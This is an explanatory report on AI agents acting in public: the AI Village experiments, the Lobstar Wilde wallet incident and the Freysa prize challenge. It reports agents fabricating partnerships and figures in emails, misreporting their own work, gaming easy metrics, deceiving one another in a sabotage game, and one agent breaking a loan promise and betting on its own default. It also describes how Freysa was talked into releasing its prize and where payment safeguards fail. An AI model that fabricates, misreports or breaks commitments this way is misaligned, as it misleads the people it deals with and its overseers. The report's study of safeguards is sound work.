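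Staff have also given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent working alone. Tekofsky reports that the lone agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village. The comparison is informal, but it suggests that a team of agents may not achieve more than one. Coordination takes time, weaker agents distract stronger ones, and every additional agent adds to the computing bill. The group is still useful for what Kokotajlo wanted to observe, such as how a false belief spreads between agents.

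### Fabricated claims and unwanted email

It is hard to tell from the outside whether an agent that makes a false claim is confused or lying. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can partly answer this. Staff reviewed 109,000 summaries of this reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, for instance by reporting a web address that did not exist or an action it had never taken.

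That is about one summary in 1,700, but the review counted only falsehoods that an agent had announced in its reasoning, so the figure does not measure how often agents say false things. The review would not have counted o3's placeholders if o3 had come to treat them as real. Tekofsky also found self-serving falsehoods with no sign of intent.

The Claude agents' email campaigns in autumn 2025 alone probably contained more than 64 false claims. The agents had built a web page to help people check whether they qualified for anti-poverty benefits, and later a daily puzzle game. They tried to send about 300 emails promoting these, most of which contained fabricated claims about partnerships with charities or how many people had taken up the game. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist.

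Kozobarich traces how one of these claims grew. The charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection in response to a pitch for the benefits checker. The agents took the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and saved a note in memory to mention it in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and that it cut manual screening time by 90%. An agent that read the note in a later session had no reason to doubt it and could exaggerate it a little further.

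The agents sent more emails over the Christmas holidays, when staff asked them to perform acts of kindness and they decided to thank people. Claude Opus 4.5 emailed a string of computing pioneers until Binksmith stepped in. *AI Village* (Downes, 2026) recounts that one of the Village's messages went to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go. Some recipients considered the messages spam. The agents had followed their instructions reasonably well, but had not considered whether a stranger would want such an email.

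Staff first told the agents not to send unsolicited messages to people. They later added the approval tool, which agents must use before contacting strangers or posting on websites meant for humans. Binksmith says the test for approval is whether the message offers substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to anyone who writes to them or to contact AI systems outside the Village.

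The tool has made a difference. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that staff denied several of DeepSeek-V3.2's requests to approach software projects in 2026, and approved a bug report that earned it credits on the relevant site. DeepSeek also withdrew an email that staff had approved, according to the same source, after noticing that it overstated a claim.

### The Easter egg game

In March 2026 staff tested deception. They asked 12 agents to build a role-playing game together, and each morning every agent secretly rolled a die. An agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day and had to slip a recognisable reference to an egg into the game. The others could call as many as four meetings a day and vote out any agent they suspected.

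With an ordinary six-sided die, there would be an average of two saboteurs a day, and each agent would have a five-in-six chance of being innocent. GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but technical problems had kept it quiet on the first day, which made the others wary. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined the blank spaces in GPT-5's code, turned them into a string of Es and Gs, and announced that it had found a hidden egg. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that the vote against GPT-5 was unanimous. GPT-5 apologised.

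The real saboteurs mostly did badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. GPT-5.1 planned to write the team's egg-scanning rules so that it could get around them later, but backed out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to sabotage, reasoning that the others might vote it out and stop it from working on the game. When it drew the saboteur role again, it went along with it.

Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an egg into the code without the others catching it, both on their second attempt. The group's software searched new code for a list of egg-related words, which grew whenever someone was caught. Opus 4.6 had six references caught on its first attempt. On its second, it drew an egg with styling code, which the word search could not detect.

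Sonnet 4.5 also showed that a confident agent can sway others even against written evidence. Kozobarich recounts that it let slip in a routine update that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. When Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped log, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some of them began to doubt the record, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

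The game shows that some current models can deceive a group of other models and learn from being caught. It offers little basis for ranking the models, because the dice rolls never made GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 the saboteur. The rules also called for deception, so the results don't show how often an agent would deceive others unprompted.

### Persuasion, and agents that check

AI Digest also published a study of persuasion in the Village in 2026, focusing on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its subtitle, as listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, is "Numbermaxxing, patternmaxxing and evangelizing" ("-maxxing" is internet slang for pursuing something to excess). Both agents had swayed others before. DeepSeek had turned the whole group against GPT-5 with a pattern in blank space, and in 2025 Gemini's complaints about broken software had led other agents to doubt their own computers.

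When DeepSeek's goal was to build relationships with outside agents, it awarded itself points for them and reported scores such as 84.25. Three other agents warned it that scoring relationships would lead it to treat them like entries in a sales database. It apologised but continued to keep score. It then reported that it had posted seven technical comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that a project's maintainer had replied. Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that none of the comments had been posted. DeepSeek lowered its own score from 98 to about 30.

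The other agents had accepted o3's list for more than eight hours. This time an agent looked for the comments and corrected the record. Newer models seem to check each other's work more often, although the loan shows they can still talk one another into things.

### The 5,000-mana loan

On Manifold, a prediction-market website, people bet a play currency called mana on future events. Claude Opus 4.6's job was to accumulate as much mana as possible there, starting with 500. It borrowed 5,000 mana from another user through messages that Opus 4.5 relayed, and bet heavily on the tennis player Jannik Sinner. On 5 August 2026 it wrote that it "absolutely" intended to repay the loan, but on 7 August it refused to do so.

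*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer who writes as floomf2653, reconstructs the two days from the Village's time-stamped recordings. On the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 realised that the loan was due the next day and that it could not easily turn its bets into cash. It had also wrongly believed that Sinner had won two major titles. floomf2653 writes that it was then considering selling its position at a loss to pay the loan.

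Early that afternoon, somebody broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account and moved most of the mana out. Opus 4.6 had left an access token, which works like a password, in a file that anyone could read. According to AI Digest's profile, the intruder took 1,765 mana and Opus 4.6 got it back. The intruder may have been trying to expose the weakness rather than profit from it.

Staff had made the other agents' wellbeing GLM-5.2's goal, and it was keeping a numbered list of attempts to manipulate them. At 3:24 pm it concluded that Opus 4.6 was facing a coordinated pressure campaign by three parties, one of which was the lender asking for the money back. Half an hour later, Opus 4.6 edited its own memory, replacing an instruction to ignore all spam with one to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".

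Meanwhile, dozens of Manifold users were urging Opus 4.6 to pay. The site charges 10 mana to send a message, so each appeal slightly increased Opus 4.6's balance. One user sent 5,000 mana and asked it to put the money towards the debt. The agents' draft account describes these payments as the community coming to Opus 4.6's aid, and puts the resulting balance at over 5,800 mana.

At noon on 7 August, Opus 4.6 said it would not repay the lender the 5,150 mana even if someone gave it the full amount, because this would "directly contradict" its goal. It had already made a token payment of 100 mana. If the balance in the draft is right, the agent could have repaid everything and kept about 650 mana, more than it had started with.

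Manifold users had opened a market on whether Opus 4.6 would keep its promise to repay. Opus 4.6 bet that it would not, so it could profit by breaking the promise. At the end of the four-month goal, it had 44.25 mana in cash and about 45 unsettled bets.

floomf2653 believes that the break-in and GLM-5.2's warnings led Opus 4.6 to see repayment as giving in to coercion. The edit to its memory fits that account well. But Opus 4.6 gave a simpler reason, which was that staff had told it to maximise its mana and repaying would reduce its mana. Both may have mattered. To separate them, someone would have to rerun the two days without GLM-5.2, and nobody has.

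Gaps in memory caused another mistake. On 7 August, Opus 4.5 found messages in its own account urging full repayment, did not remember sending them, and decided that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this explanation because it matched the pattern GLM-5.2 had been tracking. The recordings show that Opus 4.5 had sent the messages itself the previous afternoon.

### From early to late models

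Models improved markedly within 2025. Tekofsky had seen o3 regularly abandon its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, but had not seen GPT-5.2 do so. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help, when it was actually misclicking. Gemini 3 Pro carried on through setbacks without distress, though it once emptied an inbox by archiving every email in it. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at roughly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed 15 matches in a chess tournament to the older model's 8, and 18 museum exhibits in another project to the older model's 8. These counts measure speed rather than skill, and the only checkmates in the chess tournament came from agents that had a chess program choose their moves.

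Early models in the Village sometimes mistook themselves for people and planned to attend their events in person. By late 2025, agents more often assumed they were in a test, and Gemini 3 Pro referred to the date "in this simulation". This complicates the Village's purpose, because an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may treat real strangers differently.

By 2026 the agents could keep working almost indefinitely, and some struggled to stop. Opus 4.5 began writing short reflections that it called fragments, and was soon producing thousands a day and announcing milestones into the hundreds of thousands. When it was asked to beat as many games as possible, it automated arithmetic exercises until it was completing 75,000 a day, and Binksmith had to tell it that they counted for almost nothing. Opus 4.6 similarly made a website with 458 sections. In 2025 agents often failed because they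 lost track of a task or could not use a web page. The later agents could stay on task and use web pages, but they focused on raising a number that was easy to raise.

### What one Village can establish

Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, meaning that they show what can happen but not how often or why, mainly because the Village normally runs one copy of each model, with one memory. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted repeated errors in a web page, came to expect them, and mistook its next misclick for another. A fresh copy of the same model might have sold T-shirts without trouble. *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an interview, adds that agents choose what to remember and so can develop a persona through their own decisions. A habit that looks like a trait of the model may therefore come from the notes one agent happened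 to keep.

The group setting makes the agents even harder to compare, since a capable agent may do poorly after a weaker one misleads it. The scaffold is also very general. Agents that have to navigate an email website might do much better with a tool built for sending email.

To check whether a different general scaffold would help, staff ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 for four months on software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Binksmith reports that they noticed no major difference between the two copies, which is some reassurance about the Village's usual scaffold. The Village rarely had two copies of one model to compare.

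Sage has since released more than a year of the agents' transcripts and offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who analyse them. Outsiders can now count how often agents overstate their success or look for other invented documents that nobody noticed at the time.

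## How human attention and help shape what agents achieve

The AI Village's agents have raised money for charity twice. In spring 2025 they collected $1,984 while visitors talked to them in the group chat. A year later, newer and much more capable models collected $510 with the chat closed to visitors. The Village's other early successes also depended mostly on people, who took part as guests, customers, survey participants or readers.

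### The two charity fundraisers

In 2025 the agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to young children. They later opened a second donation page, for the Malaria Consortium, because supporters in the EU could not donate to the first, according to JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work. In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky credits it with setting up the original donation page, running a Twitter account, answering the public's questions and sending out a press release. Its most popular tweets, according to AI Digest, were a parody in which mosquito executives panic about the success of malaria prevention.

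In April 2026 the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders and produced far more campaign material. AI Digest lists a 29-page site, two videos, a trivia game, a memory game and a poem that would unlock at $500. Donations still came in slowly. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), one of the agents, reported $65 from two donors on the campaign's second day and $115 from three donors four days later.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
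|---|---|---|
| Models at the start | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Models added later | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 |
| Running time | About 60 hours | Similar, by design |
| Visitors in the chat | Yes | No |
| Main channels | Twitter, the chat, a press release | Sites for AI agents, a campaign website, YouTube |
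| Followers on Twitter | Hundreds | About 10 |
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |

The 2025 donor count comes from the agents' last-day appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, which reports 17 supporters for one charity and 9 for the other. The count is too high if anyone gave to both.

The drop came more from smaller gifts than from fewer donors. If the 26 donors in 2025 had given the 2026 average of $30, the total would have been $780, compared with about $1,300 if the 17 donors in 2026 had given the 2025 average. With so few donors, one or two generous people could have produced the difference, since a single $500 gift would have been a quarter of the 2025 total.

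Seventeen donors may be a decent result for a small campaign. The donation site's page for the charity, Doctors Without Borders (MSF), also lists the fundraiser NetHackathon X, which collected $1,050 from 15 supporters. That is about twice what the Village raised, from slightly fewer people.

### Why the second fundraiser raised less

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to people losing interest. Most of the 2025 money came from people who were watching the agents. After staff closed the chat, viewers could no longer prod the agents or joke with them, so they had less reason to watch. Messages on the 2026 donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), suggest that the remaining donors were fans. One donor called the agents precious and another wrote them a poem. If people give more to an agent they have talked to, closing the chat could have reduced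 the size of gifts as well as their number.

Novelty had faded too. Later fundraisers could not attract donors by being the first run by AI, and by 2026 many people were using agents at work.

The loss of outside helpers is a weaker explanation. *Research Robots*, a post on AI Village's blog, says that people's prompting inspired many of the agents' most effective actions in the 2025 campaign. Visitors also caught mistakes. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank a donor by email, it made up the address, and a person had to explain why the message would never arrive. But visitors also took up a lot of the agents' time by asking for things like a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, maths exercises in Spanish and a video game, and the agents usually obliged.

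The 2026 agents still had some help. AI Digest describes one supporter, Minuteandone, as a one-person quality-assurance department. Minuteandone reported broken links, suggested making a game, and objected that an automatic thank-you letter was misleading because no agent had written it. Minuteandone also told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which the agent had assumed it could not do.

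The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI systems, which seldom have money to give. They had spent the previous week meeting agents outside the Village and, as Tekofsky notes, kept focusing on them. On ClawPrint, an agent blogging site with 37 writers, Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

Staff rules probably pushed the agents the same way, since they let the agents write freely to other AI systems but not to strangers. On 14 April, nearly two weeks into the campaign, staff introduced a tool for requesting approval to contact people, but a bug lost the first day's requests. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) reported that the team was still waiting for answers about Reddit, GitHub and the Effective Altruism Forum. The agents did post appeals in an open thread on that forum. A reply below Claude Sonnet 4.6's appeals warned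 that they might be spam and off topic.

Appealing to agents brought in at least one gift, from an outside copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and its owner, Evan, who had met the Village's agents during an earlier project.

The agents may also have eased off because they thought they had already won. They believed the 2025 campaign had raised only $232, a figure they had seen on one agent's page. By 14 April they had $300 and were celebrating. Binksmith then told them the real total.

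All these things changed at once, and each campaign ran only once, so the totals can't show how much any one of them mattered. Staff could learn more by running two copies of the Village side by side, one with the chat open and one with it closed. That would measure the effect of visitors fairly well, but not the effect of lost novelty, because both copies would be raising money from a public that had seen agents do it before.

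### A party in the park and a party indoors

A second comparison is between the Village's two public events. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear an interactive science-fiction story by the agents, who had hoped for an audience of 100.

The agents spent weeks looking for a venue for their event. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that one venue quoted them $7,500 when they had no money. Staff eventually told them to give up and pick a public park. Visitors to the chat taught the agents to paste links instead of retyping them, so that people could open the sign-up form. Two days before the event, the form had eight names on it, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025).

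The agents still needed someone to run the event in person. Larissa Schiavo volunteered after seeing a tweet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet the day before the event. Schiavo works with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could have welfare. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes bringing a laptop and a satellite internet connection, reading the story aloud and counting the audience's votes on what happened next. When one branch of the story made no sense, Schiavo told the agents through the chat and they edited the slides. Staff had arranged for a friend to livestream the event.

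The guests were mostly people Schiavo knew, including a boss and a fiancé, along with others interested in AI safety. One said they had flown in from Texas. It is unclear how many came because of the agents' tweets and how many because a friend was hosting, but the agents had reached a small circle of people who were already curious about them.

An agent can also get credit for luck. That evening, the agents had no payment card and were trying to order Schiavo a cheese pizza when, through no effort of theirs, a running group picnicking nearby walked over and offered some spare cheese pizzas.

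A year later, on 13 June 2026, the agents held a showcase in a rented San Francisco venue. This time staff assigned Schiavo to help from the start. Schiavo signed the rental agreement, had the posters printed, did the shopping and managed the room. The agents were much more capable by then, and one tested the plans by imagining a shy guest who would not ask for help. AI Digest's newsletter advertised the event, and over 70 people signed up, but AI Digest (2026) counted 15 guests.

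The indoor event had better agents and more practical help but drew fewer people. That is evidence against the idea that the 2026 fundraiser's main problem was a lack of helpers, and it fits Tekofsky's view that the public had become less curious. But this compares only two events, and attendance could depend on the weather or on what else was happening that night.

### Customers, survey participants and subscribers

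In the summer of 2025, four agents competed to run the most profitable merchandise shop. Tekofsky puts their sales at $200, but the official results in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) are $979 in sales from 44 orders and $255 in profit. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126.

The agents were unreliable judges of their own results. o3 believed it had sold nothing when it had eight orders. Staff found four orders in Gemini 2.5 Pro's account, although according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, an AI-written log, the agent never listed a product.

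At least some of the customers were Village viewers. One bought a T-shirt they could not wear, because the agent offered only extra-small. Viewers had also helped build the shops. After Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a button that would not work, a visitor noticed that the shop's name was too long. Others invented market news, such as a boom in squirrel merchandise, and two agents designed squirrel products in response. Claude Opus 4 advertised through more than 25 online articles, some of which promised a mystery discount that did not exist.

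In September 2025, after the chat had closed, the agents had two weeks to run an experiment on how much people trust AI recommendations. They calculated that they needed 126 participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recruited 39 by sending emails, mostly to made-up addresses, and then posting on Twitter. AI Village does not describe who took part, but the Twitter account's followers are the most likely source.

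Staff intervened more than the closed chat might suggest. They upgraded the agents' account with the survey company and made the agents drop a design that promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents could provide. They also reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers, which turned out to be the most effective methods. The agents then left out the experimental condition, so they had survey responses from 39 people but no conditions to compare.

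The newsletters that the agents started in November 2025 needed the least help from staff. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside observer's essay, lists ten of them and describes the agents' efforts to engage with other blogs as spotty. The most popular, by Claude Opus 4.5, gained 98 subscribers in a week but had only 106 by the time Tekofsky reviewed the year. This suggests that existing Village viewers signed up at once and few new readers followed, although growth may also have slowed because the agent had moved on to other goals. Subscribing is free, so 98 subscribers are weaker evidence of interest than 26 donors.

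### Four kinds of help

People helped these agents by telling others about them, giving money, doing tasks and getting them past barriers. Better models could replace some of this help much more easily than the rest.

Much of the publicity came from AI Digest, which runs the website where people watch the agents, sends out a newsletter and posts highlights on Twitter. Tekofsky writes that Village viewers were often the agents' audience and customers, even after the chat closed. An identical agent on somebody's home computer would start with no audience, so the Village's results probably overstate what an unknown agent could do.

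The public's money came as gifts and purchases, while staff covered computing, the survey account and other costs. Donors gave small sums, perhaps partly because they had little to gain. The traders who sent tokens to Truth Terminal hoped that a mention would raise the price, so they could justify sending much more.

Volunteers did the physical and technical tasks for free, whereas Lobstar Wilde has paid followers to carry out tasks. As models have improved, agents have taken over some of this work. In 2025 a visitor had to explain to the agents how to paste a link, and a year later they were building working web apps for their guests. They still could not do physical tasks such as carrying a projector, and when a guest at the showcase held up a coat hanger, three agents confidently identified it as three different things.

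A person could quickly clear barriers that might otherwise stop an agent completely. Many sites ask users to prove they are human. Claude models often declined to tick a box stating that they were not robots, and most of the agents failed the picture puzzles. Other services asked for a phone number or identity documents. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and its automated moderation later removed every post o3 tried to make. LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter banned Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the last day of the 2025 fundraiser, the agents could not use either of their Twitter accounts.

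When an agent passed a platform's checks, a person had often vouched for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalls in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that the agents began the shop contest with Binksmith's details for any steps that required a human. In 2026 a supporter used a tweet to verify Gemini 3.1 Pro's Moltbook account, and later donated to the fundraiser. More capable models may find such checks easier, but if a platform wants an accountable person behind each account, no improvement in the model can provide one.

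### Persuasive skill and reach

A large experiment makes it hard to believe that the agents had enough of an audience and were simply bad at asking for money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers at raising real donations. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, worked with a fundraising company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. They paid 18 of its canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes for the best.

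Participants chatted by text with either a canvasser or an AI, without being told which, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Everyone then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the same model named on the Village's 2026 donation page. It out-raised professionals in the experiment, while in the Village it was part of a team that had weeks to work, and it helped find 17 donors.

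The researchers had supplied what the Village's agents lacked. They recruited 2,888 people, paid them for their time and connected most of them to someone who would ask for a donation, in conversations that typically lasted ten minutes. A fundraiser's total is the number of people who hear the appeal, multiplied by the share who give and by the average gift. Persuasive skill can raise the share and the gift, but it makes little difference when hardly anyone sees the appeal. If all ten or so of GPT-5.4's Twitter followers had given the campaign's average of $30, the total would have been only about $300.

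The format also affects how persuasive an agent can be. In the same paper's experiments on political opinions, AI beat champion debaters by putting more information into each reply, and it lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Tweets and donation pages leave no room for that advantage. The open chat of 2025 let an agent talk with a possible donor at length, so closing it may have deprived the agents of both an audience and their best way of persuading people.

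The experiment's results do not apply directly to charity appeals outside the study. Participants were giving away part of a £1 windfall, which is much easier than finding a card and paying $30. The AI was also instructed to use one strategy, explaining what a donation achieves. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. An agent that persuades someone to donate once may therefore have to persuade them again at the next fundraiser.

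Even so, reach seems to limit the Village more than persuasiveness does in 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that persuasive ability does not guarantee access to people, partly because platforms use verification to control who gets in. They add that audience size usually varies far more than the persuasiveness of a message, so it can matter more.

The agents were partly responsible for their limited reach. Staff rules and platform bans kept them away from many people, but the agents also chose to post almost 190,000 comments on a site with 37 writers. Attracting followers is also a skill, and general capability does not seem to guarantee it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than 400 Twitter followers by June 2025, while GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, struggled to reach ten. The donation experiment could not detect this weakness because the researchers had found the audience before the AI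 wrote anything.

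## What happens when an agent can spend money

Donors to the AI Village's fundraisers paid through charity websites, so the agents never had to handle the money. An agent with a crypto wallet can pay people itself. Blockchain transfers are normally irreversible, so a safeguard has to work before the payment goes through.

### From a message to a transfer

Suppose a stranger on X asks an agent for $300. The scaffold copies the message into the model's next prompt, along with the agent's instructions and notes. The model can pay by outputting a tool call that names a recipient, a token and an amount. The wallet software then converts the amount into the token's smallest unit and signs the payment with the private key, and the network adds the payment to the ledger.

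Software has to convert token amounts because blockchains store them as whole numbers. If a token has six decimal places, one token is 1,000,000 units. Software that assumed nine decimal places would send 1,000 times too much.

| Stage | What can stop a bad payment | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold shows the model a message | A filter on requests from strangers | A request the filter does not recognise |
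| The model decides | Instructions in the prompt | A persuasive argument, or a gap in the agent's notes |
| The model outputs a tool call | Software limits on recipients, amounts and totals, and a check on units | A bad payment within the limits |
| A person reviews the call | Refusing approval | A reviewer who approves everything |
| The wallet signs | A required second signature, or a limit built into the wallet | Anyone who controls enough keys |
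| The network records the payment | For some dollar-linked tokens, a freeze by the issuer | A recipient who moves the money quickly |

Limits enforced by software are more dependable than instructions in a prompt because they work even when the model has misunderstood something. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of rules that a program can check. One allows payments only to approved merchants and only up to a set amount each. Another caps the running total, which prevents an agent from emptying its wallet through many small payments. A program cannot check a rule against paying people the user dislikes, because somebody would have to interpret it.

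Even checkable rules depend on good records. Hua and colleagues tested their rules on agents' past runs and caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. The share rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and important actions as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. The false alarm rate was about 7% in both cases.

Human approval is more flexible, but people can get careless. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* proposes wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, and warns that an agent might deceive people into approving whatever it sends them. Hua and colleagues tie each approval to one exact tool call, so an agent with permission to pay Alice $50 would have to ask again before paying Bob or paying Alice $500.

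An operator can also put very little money in the wallet. That limits the damage from unforeseen mistakes, but only if nobody else adds to the balance.

### Lobstar Wilde and the man who asked for 4 SOL

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, announced that he had given an AI agent a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the main coin of the Solana blockchain. The agent, Lobstar Wilde, ran on OpenClaw and had its own X account. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the goal was to turn the money into $1 million, and Pash told the agent to make no mistakes. But in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he later wrote as pashpashpash, Pash said he had told the agent to be itself and have fun.

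Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR. They sent the agent 5% of the supply and arranged for its wallet to receive a fee from every trade. The agent had read a book by Georges Bataille about the need to squander excess wealth, and it began giving money to people who begged in its replies. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to the person and mock them in public.

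On 22 February an X user called "treasure David" told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, or about $320, for treatment. The agent replied that it would laugh if the uncle died, and sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR, which was all it had. The recipient sold the tokens about fifteen minutes later for around $40,000, according to the crypto news site HodlFM.

### Why $250,000 of tokens sold for $40,000

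Published values for the gift range from $250,000, in a ForkLog report, to the $450,000 in Pash's title. HodlFM gives $441,788. The price was moving so fast that the figures may come from different times of day. HodlFM also reported that the market value of all LOBSTAR fell to around $600,000 after the sale, then recovered to more than $8 million. Five per cent of $8 million is $400,000, so the higher figures would fit the price after the recovery. Soon after the transfer, the agent gave the value as a quarter of a million dollars.

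If the tokens were worth $250,000 on paper, the recipient realised

$40,000 / $250,000 = 16%

of their value. Using HodlFM's figure, he realised 9%.

The trading-pool formula from the first section explains most of the gap. Someone who sells *s* tokens into a pool of *P* tokens receives a fraction *P* / (*P* + *s*) of their paper value. For 52.4 million tokens to sell for 16% of their paper value, the pool would have to contain about 10 million tokens and $48,000. On this estimate the recipient was selling more than five times as many LOBSTAR as the pool held, and each batch he sold lowered the price of the next.

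The formula predicts a 97% fall in the price. LOBSTAR's market value fell from about $5 million to $600,000, a drop of only 88%, so other people were probably buying while he sold.

The token's price later rose to around $0.011, which would have made the gift worth about $576,000 on paper. The recipient could not have sold it for close to that amount unless the pool had grown enormously.

### Why the agent sent everything

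Pash blames a memory failure. The agent's session had crashed that morning because the name in one of its tool calls exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash came without warning, so the agent saved nothing. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

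The agent recovered its habits this way, including its habit of giving to beggars, but did not learn that it already owned about 52 million LOBSTAR. It bought about $300 worth for treasure David, checked its balance after the purchase, and mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought.

HodlFM reported a different explanation from an X user called Branch, who thought the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth roughly 4 SOL, but got the decimal places wrong and sent 1,000 times as many. LOBSTAR has six decimal places. Branch wrote that the dollar-linked token USDC has nine, but on Solana it also has six. SOL does have nine, so software that treated LOBSTAR like SOL could have made such a mistake.

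The public ledger shows how many tokens moved and where they went, but not what the model intended. Pash's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the agent sending its entire balance. If Branch were right, exactly 1,000 times the intended amount would have matched the wallet's balance by coincidence. Branch also seems to have got 52,439 by working backwards from the transfer. Still, the account of the crash comes only from Pash, so a memory failure is the probable cause but not a proven one.

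The agent posted that it had tried to send a beggar "four dollars", apparently confusing $4 with 4 SOL. This explanation does not clarify what happened.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt, though HodlFM found nothing to confirm it. The publicity was profitable. According to SolanaFloor, people traded about $42 million of LOBSTAR within 24 hours, and the agent's wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. A 0.6% fee on that volume would have brought in about $250,000. The trading would have generated those fees whether the mistake was real or staged, so they show only that there was a motive to stage it.

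A limit of $500 per payment would have blocked the transfer under either theory. Checking the balance before the purchase as well as after it would have prevented the mistake Pash describes, and checking units would have prevented the one Branch describes. Pash staked only $50,000, but the agent could give away more than that because strangers had added tokens worth several times as much. The operator of a public agent therefore needs to limit how much it can send, regardless of how much he gives it.

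Strict limits would also have changed the experiment. A list of approved recipients, for example, would have kept the tokens safe but ended the gifts to strangers that helped make the agent popular.

### Paying followers for tasks

Lobstar Wilde later paid followers about $500 each (in LOBSTAR, according to SolanaFloor) to do small tasks and send back evidence. A man in Washington sat at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone. A woman in Málaga asked a stranger on the beach what she was waiting for, and a man in Utah climbed a snowy peak and wrote a letter about it.

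The agent could therefore get things done in the physical world without relying on volunteers the way the AI Village had. But it had to judge the evidence from a distance. Pash reports that the agent disqualified three people for submitting AI-generated images or pictures from Google. Nobody has reported how many fakes it accepted.

These people also worked for an agent that was already famous, and many of them probably enjoyed taking part. An unknown agent offering $500 in an obscure token might have found it much harder to hire anyone.

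### Freysa, an agent that people paid to persuade

In November 2024 the makers of an agent called Freysa gave it control of prize money and told it never to hand the money over. Anyone could pay to send Freysa a message, and whoever persuaded it to release the money would keep it. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them won $47,316.

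The first message cost $10, and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500. Seventy percent of the fees went into the prize. At those prices, the 482 messages would have cost about $53,000 in total and added about $37,000 to the prize. The rest of the prize presumably came from a starting sum or a rise in the price of ether, the currency players paid in.

The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*. At that price, a player with a better than 1% chance of winning would come out ahead on average. The growing prize gave people a reason to keep trying as the fees rose.

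Some players posed as security auditors or appealed to trust between humans and machines, without success. The winner instead told Freysa that the function for releasing the prize was also for accepting incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called the function to accept the donation, which sent him the prize.

The rule forbade Freysa to send money, but Freysa had misidentified the transfer as incoming. Repeating the rule more firmly would not have corrected that error. A program outside the model could have checked what the function actually did, but the game would have been dishonest if no message could release the prize.

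Freysa refused 481 of 482 requests, or 99.8%, and lost the entire prize on the other one, which shows why a high refusal rate gives limited protection. Its makers wanted people to attack it and paid them for succeeding, so its defeat is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would fall for such a trick.

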